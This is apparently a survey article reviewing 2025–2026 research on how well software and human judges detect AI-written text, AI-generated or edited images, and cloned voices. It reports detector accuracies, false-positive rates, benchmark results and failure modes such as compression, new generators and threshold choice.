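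Most of these misses were in scientific writing, where the three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss, and counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%. Scientific prose may be harder because its conventions leave less room for personal style, although the test can't show this. AI-written proofs are also hard to detect. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 32% of proofs by leading models when it received text extracted from PDF files. The researchers' own detectors did better with the original LaTeX code than with extracted text, so converting the formulas probably destroys some of the evidence.

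Desai and colleagues ran the largest of the three tests, with 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. The general models may have seen these public collections in training, but their accuracy on 200 stories that appeared after their training data ended was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction. The models sometimes gave an early date in a text as proof that a person wrote it. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the three leading models they tested each changed at most four verdicts on either prose or ideas.

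Bradley Emi, one of the paper's authors, works for Pangram Labs, which also contributed credits for the research. But the finding that a general model matches Pangram at a fraction of the price hardly serves the company's interests. Outside checks also support the low false-positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period with little or no AI text, and the university teacher found that Pangram rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT as human. The miss rate is less certain. The company's own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.34%, while Desai and colleagues measured 3% for the next version on different texts.

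Error rates this low would largely solve the base-rate problem. If 100 out of 10,000 texts are AI-written, a detector that catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of the human-written texts raises 97 correct alarms and about one false one. But Gemini 4 Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. If all of those flags were errors, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false alarms in the example above, and only 66% of all alarms would be correct. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles, so some of the flags may be right.

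### Human readers

Most people do far worse than these detectors. In the review by Diel and colleagues, people's pooled accuracy for text was 52%. A newer study, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), found similar accuracy in 2,438 judgments of news fragments by 504 people. Participants correctly identified 58.4% of the AI-written material. Those who took longer than 34 seconds were right about a fragment's origin 56% of the time, and those who answered faster were right 48% of the time. These two figures average about 52%, so the 58.4% must cover a different selection of judgments. The generators were also old, with GPT-4o the most recent.

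Readers identified 59% of the false AI-written stories as AI-written, but only 45% of the true ones. Some of them may have been reacting to implausible content rather than style, which would be little help in recognizing an accurate AI-written article. People who said they were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more inclined to suspect that a story was AI-written, but they were barely more accurate.

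Experience with chatbots seems to matter much more. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are accurate and robust detectors of AI text. AI prose can therefore have features that a person could notice, even though the general public's results are near chance. But Jabarian and Imas point out that expert readers could not handle the volume of text that may need screening.

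Exposure may also explain the improvement in general models. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models now learn from a web full of AI writing, citing an estimate that 31% of the text in a quality-filtered web collection from August 2026 was AI-generated. Models are also best at recognising the styles of the most widely used generators. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers.

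### Short passages

Jabarian and Imas tested passages of fewer than 50 words, about 160 by people and 160 by each model. They left out Originality.ai because it returned a length error for some of the passages. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre, and missed 0% to 7% of the AI passages in every genre except news. It missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%, but these appear to be two and four passages out of nine. GPTZero also missed up to 20% of the AI restaurant reviews, which is somewhat firmer evidence that it struggles with short texts.

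A single sentence can sometimes be enough to identify AI-written text. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained small classifiers on sentences from scientific abstracts. The classifiers separated human from AI sentences almost perfectly when the training data matched the test data. A detector meant for all kinds of reviews or messages can't count on such a close match.

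### Human text rewritten by a model

Many writers draft a text themselves and then ask a model to improve it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested whether detectors that recognise AI-written text also recognise text improved this way. They had four small language models produce three more versions of each of 1,800 human texts: a new text, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own text. They set each detector's false-positive rate at 1%.

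Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of the new AI texts but only 31% of the human texts rewritten by AI. Binoculars caught 94% and 15%. Rewriting hid AI texts much less effectively, with the two detectors still catching 78% and 83% of them. Perrone and Romano link the difference both to the human origin of the drafts and to how much the models changed them. A high score on new AI text is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise AI editing.

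The benchmark covers only research detectors and small generators, and newer systems do better. Desai and colleagues used a collection that includes texts from the benchmark and other human texts that models had rewritten or polished. In the smaller sample, the leading general models correctly classified the prose of 77% to 81% of such documents, compared with at least 96% of fully AI-written ones. Rewritten human text was still their weakest category for prose.

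Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement about how texts should be labeled. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including versions from one benchmark in which a median of only 2% of the words had changed. Pangram labels a text "AI-assisted" only if the editing exceeds a certain amount. Because the definitions conflict, the researchers didn't score Pangram on this category, and the 97% for both detectors refers only to fully AI-written texts.

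Dycke and colleagues, whose work Perrone and Romano summarise, define τ as the smallest share of AI-written tokens that makes a whole document count as AI. If a model wrote 300 words of a 1,000-word essay, the essay is AI text when τ is 0.1 and human text when τ is 0.5, so the same detector output would be right under one definition and wrong under the other. Many test collections have no stated τ, so scores on them can measure different things.

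Mixed authorship also makes it difficult to say which parts a model wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a small trial in which Pangram 4.1 gave a 93% human rating to a published article that openly included passages by ChatGPT-4o. The detector labelled segments containing some of these passages as human with high confidence. In another part of the trial, unchanged sentences received a different label after the surrounding text changed. The trial is too small to give an error rate, but it is a reason for caution about accusing someone on the basis of a single highlighted sentence.

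A person can also take ideas from a model and express them in their own words. A prose detector that labels such a text human is correct, but a teacher may care more about who came up with the ideas. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise AI-generated ideas in stories that people had written from them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both labelled the prose human every time, but Claude recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of cases and Gemini in only 30%. Detecting AI-generated ideas is much less dependable across models than detecting AI prose.

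### New models and changes in human writing

Detectors can also fail when a new model comes out. After the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that the detector Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it had been nearly perfect on older models. Its performance improved greatly with an update in May. At about the same time, Pangram reported that it detected 99.5% of text from GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues can't explain the discrepancy, but suggest that the length of the texts or their unusual prompts and data may have contributed. Their own classifiers showed the same weakness. One trained on output from Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of the text from gpt-oss-120b.

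Detection depends on how a generator was trained as well as on its age. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial detectors often classify text as human when it comes from models that have not been trained to follow instructions. Detectors can also be unfamiliar with a text's language. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in languages other than English, and an open detector caught 36%. Desai and colleagues excluded other languages when they calculated their very low false-positive rates, so those rates apply only to English.

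Detector developers can generate new training examples soon after an AI model's release, but they can't do the same when human writing changes. Ren and colleagues simulated this problem by training a classifier on abstracts from 2010 and testing it on later ones, all from before the spread of chatbots. It wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 27% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text in a collection attributed 2% of sentences to AI in the human abstracts from 2010 and 15% in those from 2020.

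The same thing could happen to detectors that learn from human texts written before 2022. Newer texts are risky as training data, since a model may have written them, and people's own style may shift as they read more AI prose. Ren and colleagues kept their detector's false-positive rate at about 10% in both 2010 and 2020 by adapting it to batches of current, unlabelled text, but this version was worse at catching AI text. The only other solution they know of is to pay people to write under supervision, but paid writing may differ from what people write for themselves.

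## Can AI-generated images be detected?

Generating a photorealistic picture takes about as little effort as generating a page of text. Commercial generators typically take less than a minute and charge between a few cents and a few tens of cents per picture. Users only have to describe what they want. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested detectors on portraits made with prompts such as "A professional headshot of a woman in her 50s with grey hair". Costs also seem to be falling. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a June 2026 Ars Technica headline that calls Nano Banana 2 Lite Google's fastest and cheapest image model yet.

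Altering a genuine photograph is just as easy. Many of the edited images in the benchmark *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) required only an instruction to the generator to remove a named object or replace it with a new one. According to *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025), swapping faces once required photographs of both people, often tens of thousands. Newer tools such as Inswapper work from existing photographs without further training.

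Some AI-generated images still look artificial, so a forger may have to make several and choose the best. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results for an experiment with human judges. Even ten attempts would cost a few dollars at most.

### Traces in the pixels

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) attributes the regularities that early detectors looked for in GAN images to upsampling, the enlargement of a small internal image. Suppose a row of the small image has brightness values 10, 30 and 20, and the generator doubles its width by repeating each value. The row becomes 10, 10, 30, 30, 20, 20, so every other difference between neighbours is zero. Real generators smooth the result, but a faint regularity can remain. A Fourier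 transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, shows such a regularity as a peak at one frequency.

Cameras also leave traces, because the cells of a sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light. Photographs from one camera therefore share a faint pattern, overlaid with random noise. Software can subtract a smoothed copy of a picture and check whether the remainder looks like sensor noise. Missing sensor noise is only weak evidence that a picture is AI-generated, because compression or a phone's noise reduction can also remove it from a genuine photograph. Reagvis Labs, a team in the NTIRE challenge, included a network that analyzes these remainders in its ensemble of six models, but gave it only about 9% of the total weight.

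Another method uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the picture. The detector DIRE, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) mention in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, adds noise to a picture, removes it with the model and measures the

reconstruction error = average of |x − R(x)|

where x is the original value of a pixel and R(x) its value after reconstruction. Diffusion models usually reproduce AI-generated pictures more closely than photographs, so a small error suggests a fake. The method probably works best when the model resembles the one that made the picture.

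The most successful recent detectors start from large vision models trained for other purposes, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learned from unlabelled pictures. The model turns each picture into a list of roughly a thousand or more numbers, and a classifier learns which combinations are typical of AI images. It is often unclear which visible property the classifier relies on, so its verdicts are hard to explain to a court or an accused person.

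### Compression, resizing and screenshots

JPEG compression discards fine detail first, and that detail contains many of these traces. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on images from one generator, Qwen-Image, and tested them on images from seven generators. They then repeated the test after compressing the images to three quality levels and after blurring them.

| Accuracy (%) | Main evidence | Unaltered | JPEG 90 | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 | Strongest blur |
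|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Neighbouring pixels | 89 | 89 | 78 | 68 | 87 |
| DRCT | Training on diffusion reconstructions | 69 | 61 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| UniFD | CLIP features | 79 | 78 | 79 | 71 | 81 |
| DINO-Det | DINO features | 93 | 93 | 91 | 83 | 91 |

NPR, which looks for upsampling traces, lost 21 percentage points at the lowest JPEG quality. The two detectors based on pretrained features lost 8 and 10 points at that quality and hardly any at the middle setting. Blur had little effect on NPR, so an alteration that is obvious to a viewer doesn't necessarily harm a detector most.

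Resizing blends old pixels into new ones, which disturbs both upsampling patterns and sensor noise. A screenshot usually does the same, because it records the picture at its on-screen size, and it also discards the original file's metadata. Jiang and colleagues didn't test screenshots, but screenshots would probably disturb pretrained features least, since those features depend less on exact pixel values.

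### Face swaps

Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, made more than 500,000 face swaps with two generators, SimSwap and Inswapper. They tested six open-source detectors on these fakes and on the genuine photographs from three public collections. They state in their summary that fewer than half of the detectors had an AUROC above 60%. This is true for Inswapper, where only MAT (80%) and SBI (76%) did. For SimSwap, three of the six did: SBI (96%), MAT (80%) and CADDM (78%). The other three scored between 52% and 57%.

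A high AUROC didn't guarantee accurate classification. On SimSwap fakes from one collection, the detector MAT had an AUROC of 90% but an accuracy of only 50% at the usual threshold of 0.5, because it labeled nearly every face as fake.

Pirogov and Artemev also shrank the fakes to at most 128 pixels. SBI's AUROC for SimSwap fell from 96% to 39%, so it usually gave a shrunken fake a lower score than a genuine photograph. SBI detects fakes by the seams where a new face meets the old picture, and shrinking probably blurs them. However, the researchers altered only the fakes, so the detectors could also react to the difference in quality. Compressing the fakes raised MAT's AUROC from 80% to 88%, apparently because MAT treated compression as a sign of forgery. The detectors date from 2019 to 2023, so the test is also a poor guide to the best current software.

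A newer competition on degraded face swaps had better results. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026), the winning team reached an AUROC of 92% on 1,000 images it had never seen, and the seventh team reached 76%. The degradations included noise, compression, blur and a faint enlarged copy of the picture laid over itself.

### The NTIRE 2026 challenge on wholly generated images

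The other 2026 detection challenge at NTIRE, a series of image-processing workshops, covered fully AI-generated images. Gushchin and colleagues collected 108,750 genuine images and 185,750 AI images from 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The training set covered 20 open-source generators, and the organisers reserved most of the strongest generators for validation and testing. They applied one to five distortions in succession to half of the test images, and the whole challenge used 36 types of distortion. They processed genuine and AI images the same way, so detectors could not identify the fakes by poor quality alone.

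Of 511 registered participants, 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The table shows four of the nine highest-ranked teams.

| Team (rank) | AUROC, unaltered images (%) | AUROC, altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MICV (1) | 99.7 | 97.2 |
| Ant International (2) | 99.7 | 97.2 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard (3) | 97.9 | 92.5 |
| Shallow Real (9) | 99.5 | 83.4 |

Shallow Real was almost as good as the winners on unaltered images but fell behind them on distorted ones. Both leading teams averaged the outputs of several large DINOv3 models. They also trained on varied collections of images, about a million for Ant International and several million for MICV, which they distorted with increasing severity. MICV's collection included images from commercial generators such as Seedream and Nano Banana Pro, which are closely related to models in the test, so its score is only partial evidence that its detector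 can recognise images from unfamiliar generators.

A detector with an AUROC of 97.2% can still miss many fakes if it must keep false alarms rare. If the scores of genuine and AI images were normally distributed with equal spread, it would catch about 65% of AI images while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine ones. With an AUROC of 99.7%, it would catch about 95%. The challenge didn't require teams to set a threshold, so their actual rates could be quite different.

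Such a detector is cheap to run. Ant International's system checks 2.2 images per second on one A100 graphics processor, so a million images would take about 126 hours. At typical rental prices, this would cost a few hundred dollars, or a few hundredths of a cent per image. Checking an image this way costs much less than generating one, which isn't true of checking a text with the commercial detector Pangram. The main obstacle to mass screening of images is accuracy.

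### New generators and local edits

Detectors that have not been updated perform poorly on current generators. Jiang and colleagues report that several detectors with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on genuine and fake items) of 91% to 96% on GenImage, a benchmark of images from generators dating from 2022 or earlier, reached only 52% to 79% on new, wholly generated images. Most of the errors were missed fakes. UniFD correctly classified about 99% of genuine photographs but caught less than 3% of the images from each of the seven generators tested. A detector that did well on one new generator could fail on another. ForgeLens caught 99% of images from OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 and none from Google's Nano Banana 2, although both samples were fairly small.

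Retraining on images from Qwen-Image raised UniFD's accuracy from 50% to 79%, and that of another detector, LTD, from 56% to 93%. The best detector reached 96%. Much of the failure therefore came from outdated training data, which a developer with access to a recent generator can correct. The researchers had discarded fakes that scored poorly for visual quality, so the result doesn't depend on obviously bad pictures.

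The same training hardly helped with edited photographs. When only an object or a region had changed, the retrained detectors had a balanced accuracy between 52% and 63%. Without retraining, the best result was 71%, from a detector called PROBE. Most of an edited picture still comes from a genuine photograph, so a detector that summarises the whole picture may dilute the evidence from the altered part. Some teams in the face-swap challenge addressed this by scoring small patches separately and using only the most suspicious ones. Detectors therefore protect a newspaper much less well against a subtly altered photograph than against a wholly invented scene.

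### Multimodal language models as detectors

General-purpose models that accept images can also judge whether an image is AI-generated and give reasons. Salamon and colleagues tested six of them on 50 genuine face photographs and 350 AI-generated portraits from seven generators. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, at 79%, followed by Gemini 3 at 70%. Seed 1.6 was the least accurate, at 57%. Portraits from Flux.2 Pro were the easiest to identify, with an average accuracy of 81% across the six models, and those from Gemini 3 were the hardest, at 50%. Models were not significantly better at identifying images from their own developer's generators.

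In a second experiment, the models had to pick the fake from a genuine and a generated portrait shown side by side. This raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 83% but lowered Gemini 2.5's from 63% to 46%. When the fake came from Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 picked it only 21% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so Gemini 2.5 evidently detected a difference between the pictures but mislabelled them. Possibly the Gemini 3 portraits had more of the features it associates with photographs than the real snapshots did.

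These scores are well below those of the best specialised detectors, although the test sets differ. They may also be out of date, because Salamon and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.2, and later general models are much better at recognising AI text. The same may not be true of images, but general models can probably score above 79%.

### Human viewers

Pavão's online experiment used 120 pictures of men and women, some photographs and the others hand-picked images from Midjourney v7. In 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, 165 people classified 54% correctly. They recognised 52% of the AI images and 56% of the photographs, a d-prime of only about 0.2. Those who came back for further sessions hardly improved. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%, so the choice of pictures strongly affected the average.

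Participants took 7.3 seconds per picture on average, and slower answers were more often correct. Pavão concludes that careful inspection helps and that people scrolling through a news feed would do even worse. But the experiment didn't assign viewing times, so slower participants may have been more motivated or more skilled.

In a study by Högemann and colleagues (2025), participants correctly identified 29% of images from FLUX.1-dev as AI-generated, compared with 64% of AI images overall. According to Ramos, the participants were 104 adults, who judged images of landscapes, architecture and interiors. Older participants did worse, while education, media work and experience with AI tools or image editing made no significant difference. The 64% can't be compared directly with Pavão's 54%, which also covers photographs.

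Some people seem to be consistently better than others at detecting AI-generated faces. Ramos reports that Chow and colleagues (2026) found this in a test of 250 adults, although average accuracy was only about 61%. An organisation could in principle use a test to select good judges, but hiring people who are good at recognising faces would not be enough, since super-recognisers were close to chance with synthetic ones. In another study in the review, by Sarno and colleagues (2026), 166 adults identified AI faces at a rate below chance.

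### Faces, scenes and documents

The signs that an image is AI-generated vary with the kind of image. A face swap may have a seam around the face, and a generated landscape may have the wrong texture or lighting. A receipt has large plain areas and sharp letters, so a detector has little texture to examine, but a person can check whether the prices add up to the total.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about 12,000 posters, charts, receipts, tables and screenshots. Four of the five detectors tested on it caught only 8% to 17% of the fakes made with GPT-Image-2. The fifth, NPR, caught 81% and wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine items. Jiang and colleagues tested NPR on general pictures and found that it caught 91% of images from the same generator but wrongly flagged 38% of genuine photographs. The two teams may have used different versions of NPR. NPR's success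 with documents may also depend partly on how the files were saved, because Wang and colleagues found it highly sensitive to JPEG compression.

Detectors are also unreliable on scientific figures. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), the detector PatchFor recognised 95% of figures from a GPT generator but only 12% of those from Google's Banana. Most detectors did clearly worse when figures were compressed, blurred or had noise added.

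The hardest kind of image varies by detector. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors separately on natural images, documents and mixed pages such as news sites. With fakes from GPT Image2, the detector GAPL was most accurate on mixed pages (86%) and least accurate on documents (68%). With fakes from Nano Banana2, the detector IAPL was 89% accurate on natural images but 47% accurate on mixed pages. With the same detector and generator, IAPL's accuracy would be 81% in a test with four natural images for every mixed page, and 56% in a test with four mixed pages for every natural image.

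## Can synthetic and cloned voices be detected?

A forger needs only about 10 seconds of recorded speech to clone someone's voice, according to AIP Publishing. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from two recorded prompts each. They used ElevenLabs, the company whose tool produced the fake Biden robocall of January 2024 and whose cloning service costs as little as $5 a month. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* reports that ElevenLabs suggests at least 30 minutes of audio, but evidently for better quality.

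King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, explains why so little audio is enough. In "zero-shot" cloning, the system uses the sample while generating speech, so nobody has to retrain the model for each new voice. Open-source systems such as F5-TTS and StyleTTS 2 can also clone voices, so a forger doesn't need an account that a company could close. Current generators produce a different version each time, and a forger can use speech recognition and speaker verification software to discard versions with wrong words or a poor likeness, as developers often do.

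Faking a live conversation also requires speed. The forger can have a text-to-speech system read out typed or AI-written replies, or speak normally and let voice conversion software change the voice. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used clones made with two systems designed for fast output: Cartesia's Sonic, which the company describes as low-latency, and CosyVoice 2, which can play the start of a sentence before it has generated the end.

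### How speech detectors work

A speech detector first turns the recording into features, which are numbers that describe the sound, and then classifies them. Older detectors compute features with fixed formulas. They divide the recording into short stretches and measure how much energy each contains at each frequency, which produces a spectrogram. King considers constant-Q cepstral coefficients the most important features of this kind. They come from frequency bands whose width grows with pitch, so that

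Q = f / Δf

stays constant, where f is the centre of a band and Δf its width. If Q is 20, the band at 200 Hz is 10 Hz wide and the band at 4,000 Hz is 200 Hz wide. Measuring a band takes roughly 1/Δf seconds, so the detector needs a tenth of a second for the low band but only five thousandths for the high one. It can therefore separate low tones finely and still notice very brief irregularities at high frequencies.

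Many of the useful traces come from the vocoder, the part of a generator that produces the final waveform. According to King, the best detectors still rely mainly on small flaws in the waveform. One team in a 2022 challenge wrote rules to detect stretches of complete digital silence and empty frequency bands, which can arise when software raises the sampling rate of a recording. Such rules are easy to explain to a user but easy to defeat, for example by adding faint noise.

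AASIST, a widely used detector from 2022, learns its features from the waveform and arranges them as two networks of points, one for frequency bands and one for moments in time. A step called graph attention then updates each point with information from the others, using learned weights to set how much each contributes. This lets the detector combine clues that are far apart, such as an odd sound at the start of a word and a missing frequency at the end.

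Newer detectors often put a large pretrained speech model in front of AASIST. One such model, XLS-R, was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, with no labels marking which recordings were fake. The training task was to identify hidden parts of a recording from the surrounding sound. Because the model learns a lot about genuine speech from this task, the detector needs far fewer labelled fakes. However, King warns that further training on known fakes can make a detector better at recognising fakes from the same generators but worse at recognising fakes from new ones.

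### Telephones, codecs and noise

A digital recording can contain only frequencies below half its sampling rate. At 16,000 samples per second the limit is 8,000 Hz, but a traditional telephone line uses 8,000 samples per second and loses everything above 4,000 Hz. It would remove a faint pattern left by a vocoder at 6,000 Hz, for example. Newer calling standards keep more of the range but still compress the speech with a codec, software that discards detail to reduce the amount of data.

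Transmission can also make a genuine voice look fake. When someone saves an old-fashioned phone call at 16,000 samples per second, the band above 4,000 Hz stays empty, which is the sign of upsampling that the 2022 team looked for. Noise suppression can replace a speaker's pauses with complete silence. Neural codecs reconstruct speech with a neural network, and many of the latest generators use the same kind of codec to produce their waveforms, so genuine speech that has passed through one may contain some of the same traces as a clone.

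Background noise hides faint traces of synthesis. King reports equal error rates above 20% (chance is 50%) for noisy fakes in the 2022 challenge. Unfamiliar languages could also cause errors, since a detector trained on English may treat a sound or rhythm it wasn't trained on as a flaw.

The latest results from the ASVspoof challenges confirm some of these weaknesses. The series began to protect speaker verification systems, which check a caller's identity by voice. *ASVspoof 5* has recordings from about 2,000 speakers and fakes from 32 attack algorithms, and the people who contributed the fakes first tested them against stand-in detectors. In the results published in April 2026, many of the 53 teams did well overall, but performance fell on speech that had passed through neural codecs and under adversarial attacks, in which a forger alters the waveform to mislead a detector.

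### Detectors on social media audio

Detectors perform much worse on audio circulating online. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and X. They labelled a clip fake if it was identified in the video as AI-generated or if the words were clearly out of character for the speaker, and left out doubtful cases. They compared detectors' results on these clips with their results on ASVspoof 2019, a laboratory test set, and ITW, an older collection of English clips from YouTube.

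| Equal error rate (%) | Type | ASVspoof 2019 | ITW | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | Trained from scratch | 7.9 | 51.5 | 48.8 |
| RawNet2 | Trained from scratch | 6.0 | 44.9 | 47.6 |
| RawGAT-ST | Trained from scratch | 1.9 | 33.2 | 42.1 |
| LibriSeVoc | Trained from scratch | 36.6 | 26.2 | 42.0 |
| AASIST | Trained from scratch | 1.9 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| XLSR+AASIST | Pretrained front end | 0.2 | 7.3 | 49.4 |
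| ML_SSLFG | Pretrained front end | 0.5 | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| XLSR+SLS | Pretrained front end | 40.5 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| ALLM4ADD | Audio language model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 43.7 |
| HoliAntiSpoof | Audio language model | 1.1 | 18.5 | 42.5 |
| FT-GRPO | Audio language model | 0.5 | 27.0 | 50.0 |

Nine of the 11 detectors had an equal error rate below 8% on the laboratory set, but all of them were between 40% and 50% on ML-ITW. XLSR+SLS did badly on all three sets, so its scores may reflect a problem with the set-up. Two detectors with pretrained front ends still worked well on ITW but failed on the newer ML-ITW.

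Outdated training data explains part of the failure. Li and colleagues trained XLSR+AASIST on eight collections and tested each version on ML-ITW. The equal error rate was 49% after training on ASVspoof 2019, 43% after ASVspoof 5 and 28% after SpoofCeleb, the lowest of the eight. Better data helps a great deal, but 28% is still far too high for most uses.

Unfamiliar languages don't seem to be the main cause. AASIST had an equal error rate of 34% on English clips and 35% on average across the 14 languages, and two other detectors did no better on English than on average. Results varied widely between languages, and ML_SSLFG had an equal error rate of 1% for Hebrew but 80% for French, where it usually rated genuine clips as more suspicious than fake ones. Some languages have few clips, so these extremes may depend on a handful of speakers or videos.

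The platforms also complicate the comparison. About 92% of the YouTube clips are genuine, while 86% of those from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, are fake. A detector that reacts to one platform's compression could therefore gain or lose accuracy regardless of how well it recognizes synthetic speech.

Badly set thresholds caused further errors. On ITW, XLSR+AASIST had an equal error rate of 7%, so it would have been 93% accurate at the ideal threshold, but its actual accuracy was 56%. On ML-ITW its accuracy was 27%, about what it would have scored by labeling every clip fake. By contrast, the version trained on ASVspoof 5 labeled nearly every clip genuine.

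Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, studied this problem with five detectors and two collections of social media audio. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and the hit rate H:

F1 = 2PH / (P + H)

On ITW, F1 fell from 91% to 65% when the threshold was no longer chosen using the test labels. On the SocialDF collection, F1 was 53% with a threshold chosen that way and 51% with one set in advance. The threshold mattered less on SocialDF, probably because the scores hardly separated fake clips from genuine ones.

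How an F1 of 53% compares with guessing depends on the share of clips that are fake. A program that calls every clip fake would have an F1 of 67% if half of the clips were fake and 41% on ML-ITW, where about a quarter are.

Detectors can do much better on cleaner audio with suitable training data. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested their own detector, a pretrained model combined with AASIST, on English clips and fakes from 138 generators. It was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only about 84% on fakes from diffusion models and from systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text. Much of the test audio came from public research collections, so this result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on clips that a social media platform has compressed.

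*RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) tests detectors on processed speech in four languages, which should show how much they have improved on compressed audio. But it ranks entries only by equal error rate, so a winning detector could still fail with a threshold fixed in advance.

### Live calls

Most detectors analyse a finished recording, but a person on the phone needs a warning before sending money or revealing a password. Barrington and colleagues point out that checking live calls would raise serious privacy concerns, because software would have to listen to everyone's conversations. The software would also need to be very accurate, since almost all calls are genuine.

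Checking a call repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a phone app analyses four seconds at a time, about the length that Li and colleagues used, and wrongly flags 1% of genuine segments. A five-minute call has 75 segments. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁵ = 53%.

Errors within one call are probably related, because the speaker and connection stay the same, so the real figure would be lower. The app could also average scores over a longer stretch, which should reduce random errors but would delay the warning. Averaging wouldn't help if the phone line made every segment look suspicious.

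### Human listeners

Barrington and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the voice clones without software. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time. The median listener heard the same speaker in 83% of pairs with a clone and the real person, 100% of pairs with two real recordings of one person, and 11% of pairs with two similar-sounding people.

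In the other experiment, 300 listeners judged single clips and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. That corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.7, compared with 0.20 for the voices in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues. Longer clips and spontaneous speech made the task easier. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the two effects were hard to separate.

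Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, but this may work less well against voice conversion. They generated their cloned speech from transcripts, so the software had to produce the rhythm and hesitations of spontaneous speech itself. A forger using voice conversion speaks spontaneously, and the software may preserve much of that rhythm.

Listeners did even worse with clones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The study tested for hyperrealism, an effect known from AI-generated faces, which people sometimes judge to be human more often than real faces. In the first experiment with clones, 50 listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a later one, the figures were 70% and 72%. Clones didn't seem more human than real voices overall, but listeners could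 barely tell them apart, with d-prime scores of only 0.10 and 0.13, where 0 means no ability to distinguish them.

Lavan and colleagues gave ElevenLabs about four minutes of speech per person and removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned recordings, which probably made this test harder. Listeners found it much easier to recognise AI voices that didn't copy anyone, and called only about 40% of them human. They also judged the same real voices to be human more often when the other voices were generic (81%) than when they were clones (62%), so the fakes in a test can change how people judge the real ones.

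This effect may help explain a change that Müller and Choong found in an online listening game with 1,768 players. Accuracy on real voices was 64%, down from 73% in a similar game in 2021, while accuracy on fakes barely changed (71%, down from 73%). Müller and Choong conclude that people trust real recordings less, and haven't become worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. However, the overall rates imply d-prime fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so players also became worse at telling fake from real. The genuine clips came partly from online and crowdsourced recordings, and poor sound quality may have made some of them seem artificial.

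Players recognised 86% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5 but only 61% of those from commercial services, so the fakes in a research challenge can be much easier for people to recognise than the ones a fraudster can buy. Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than 15.

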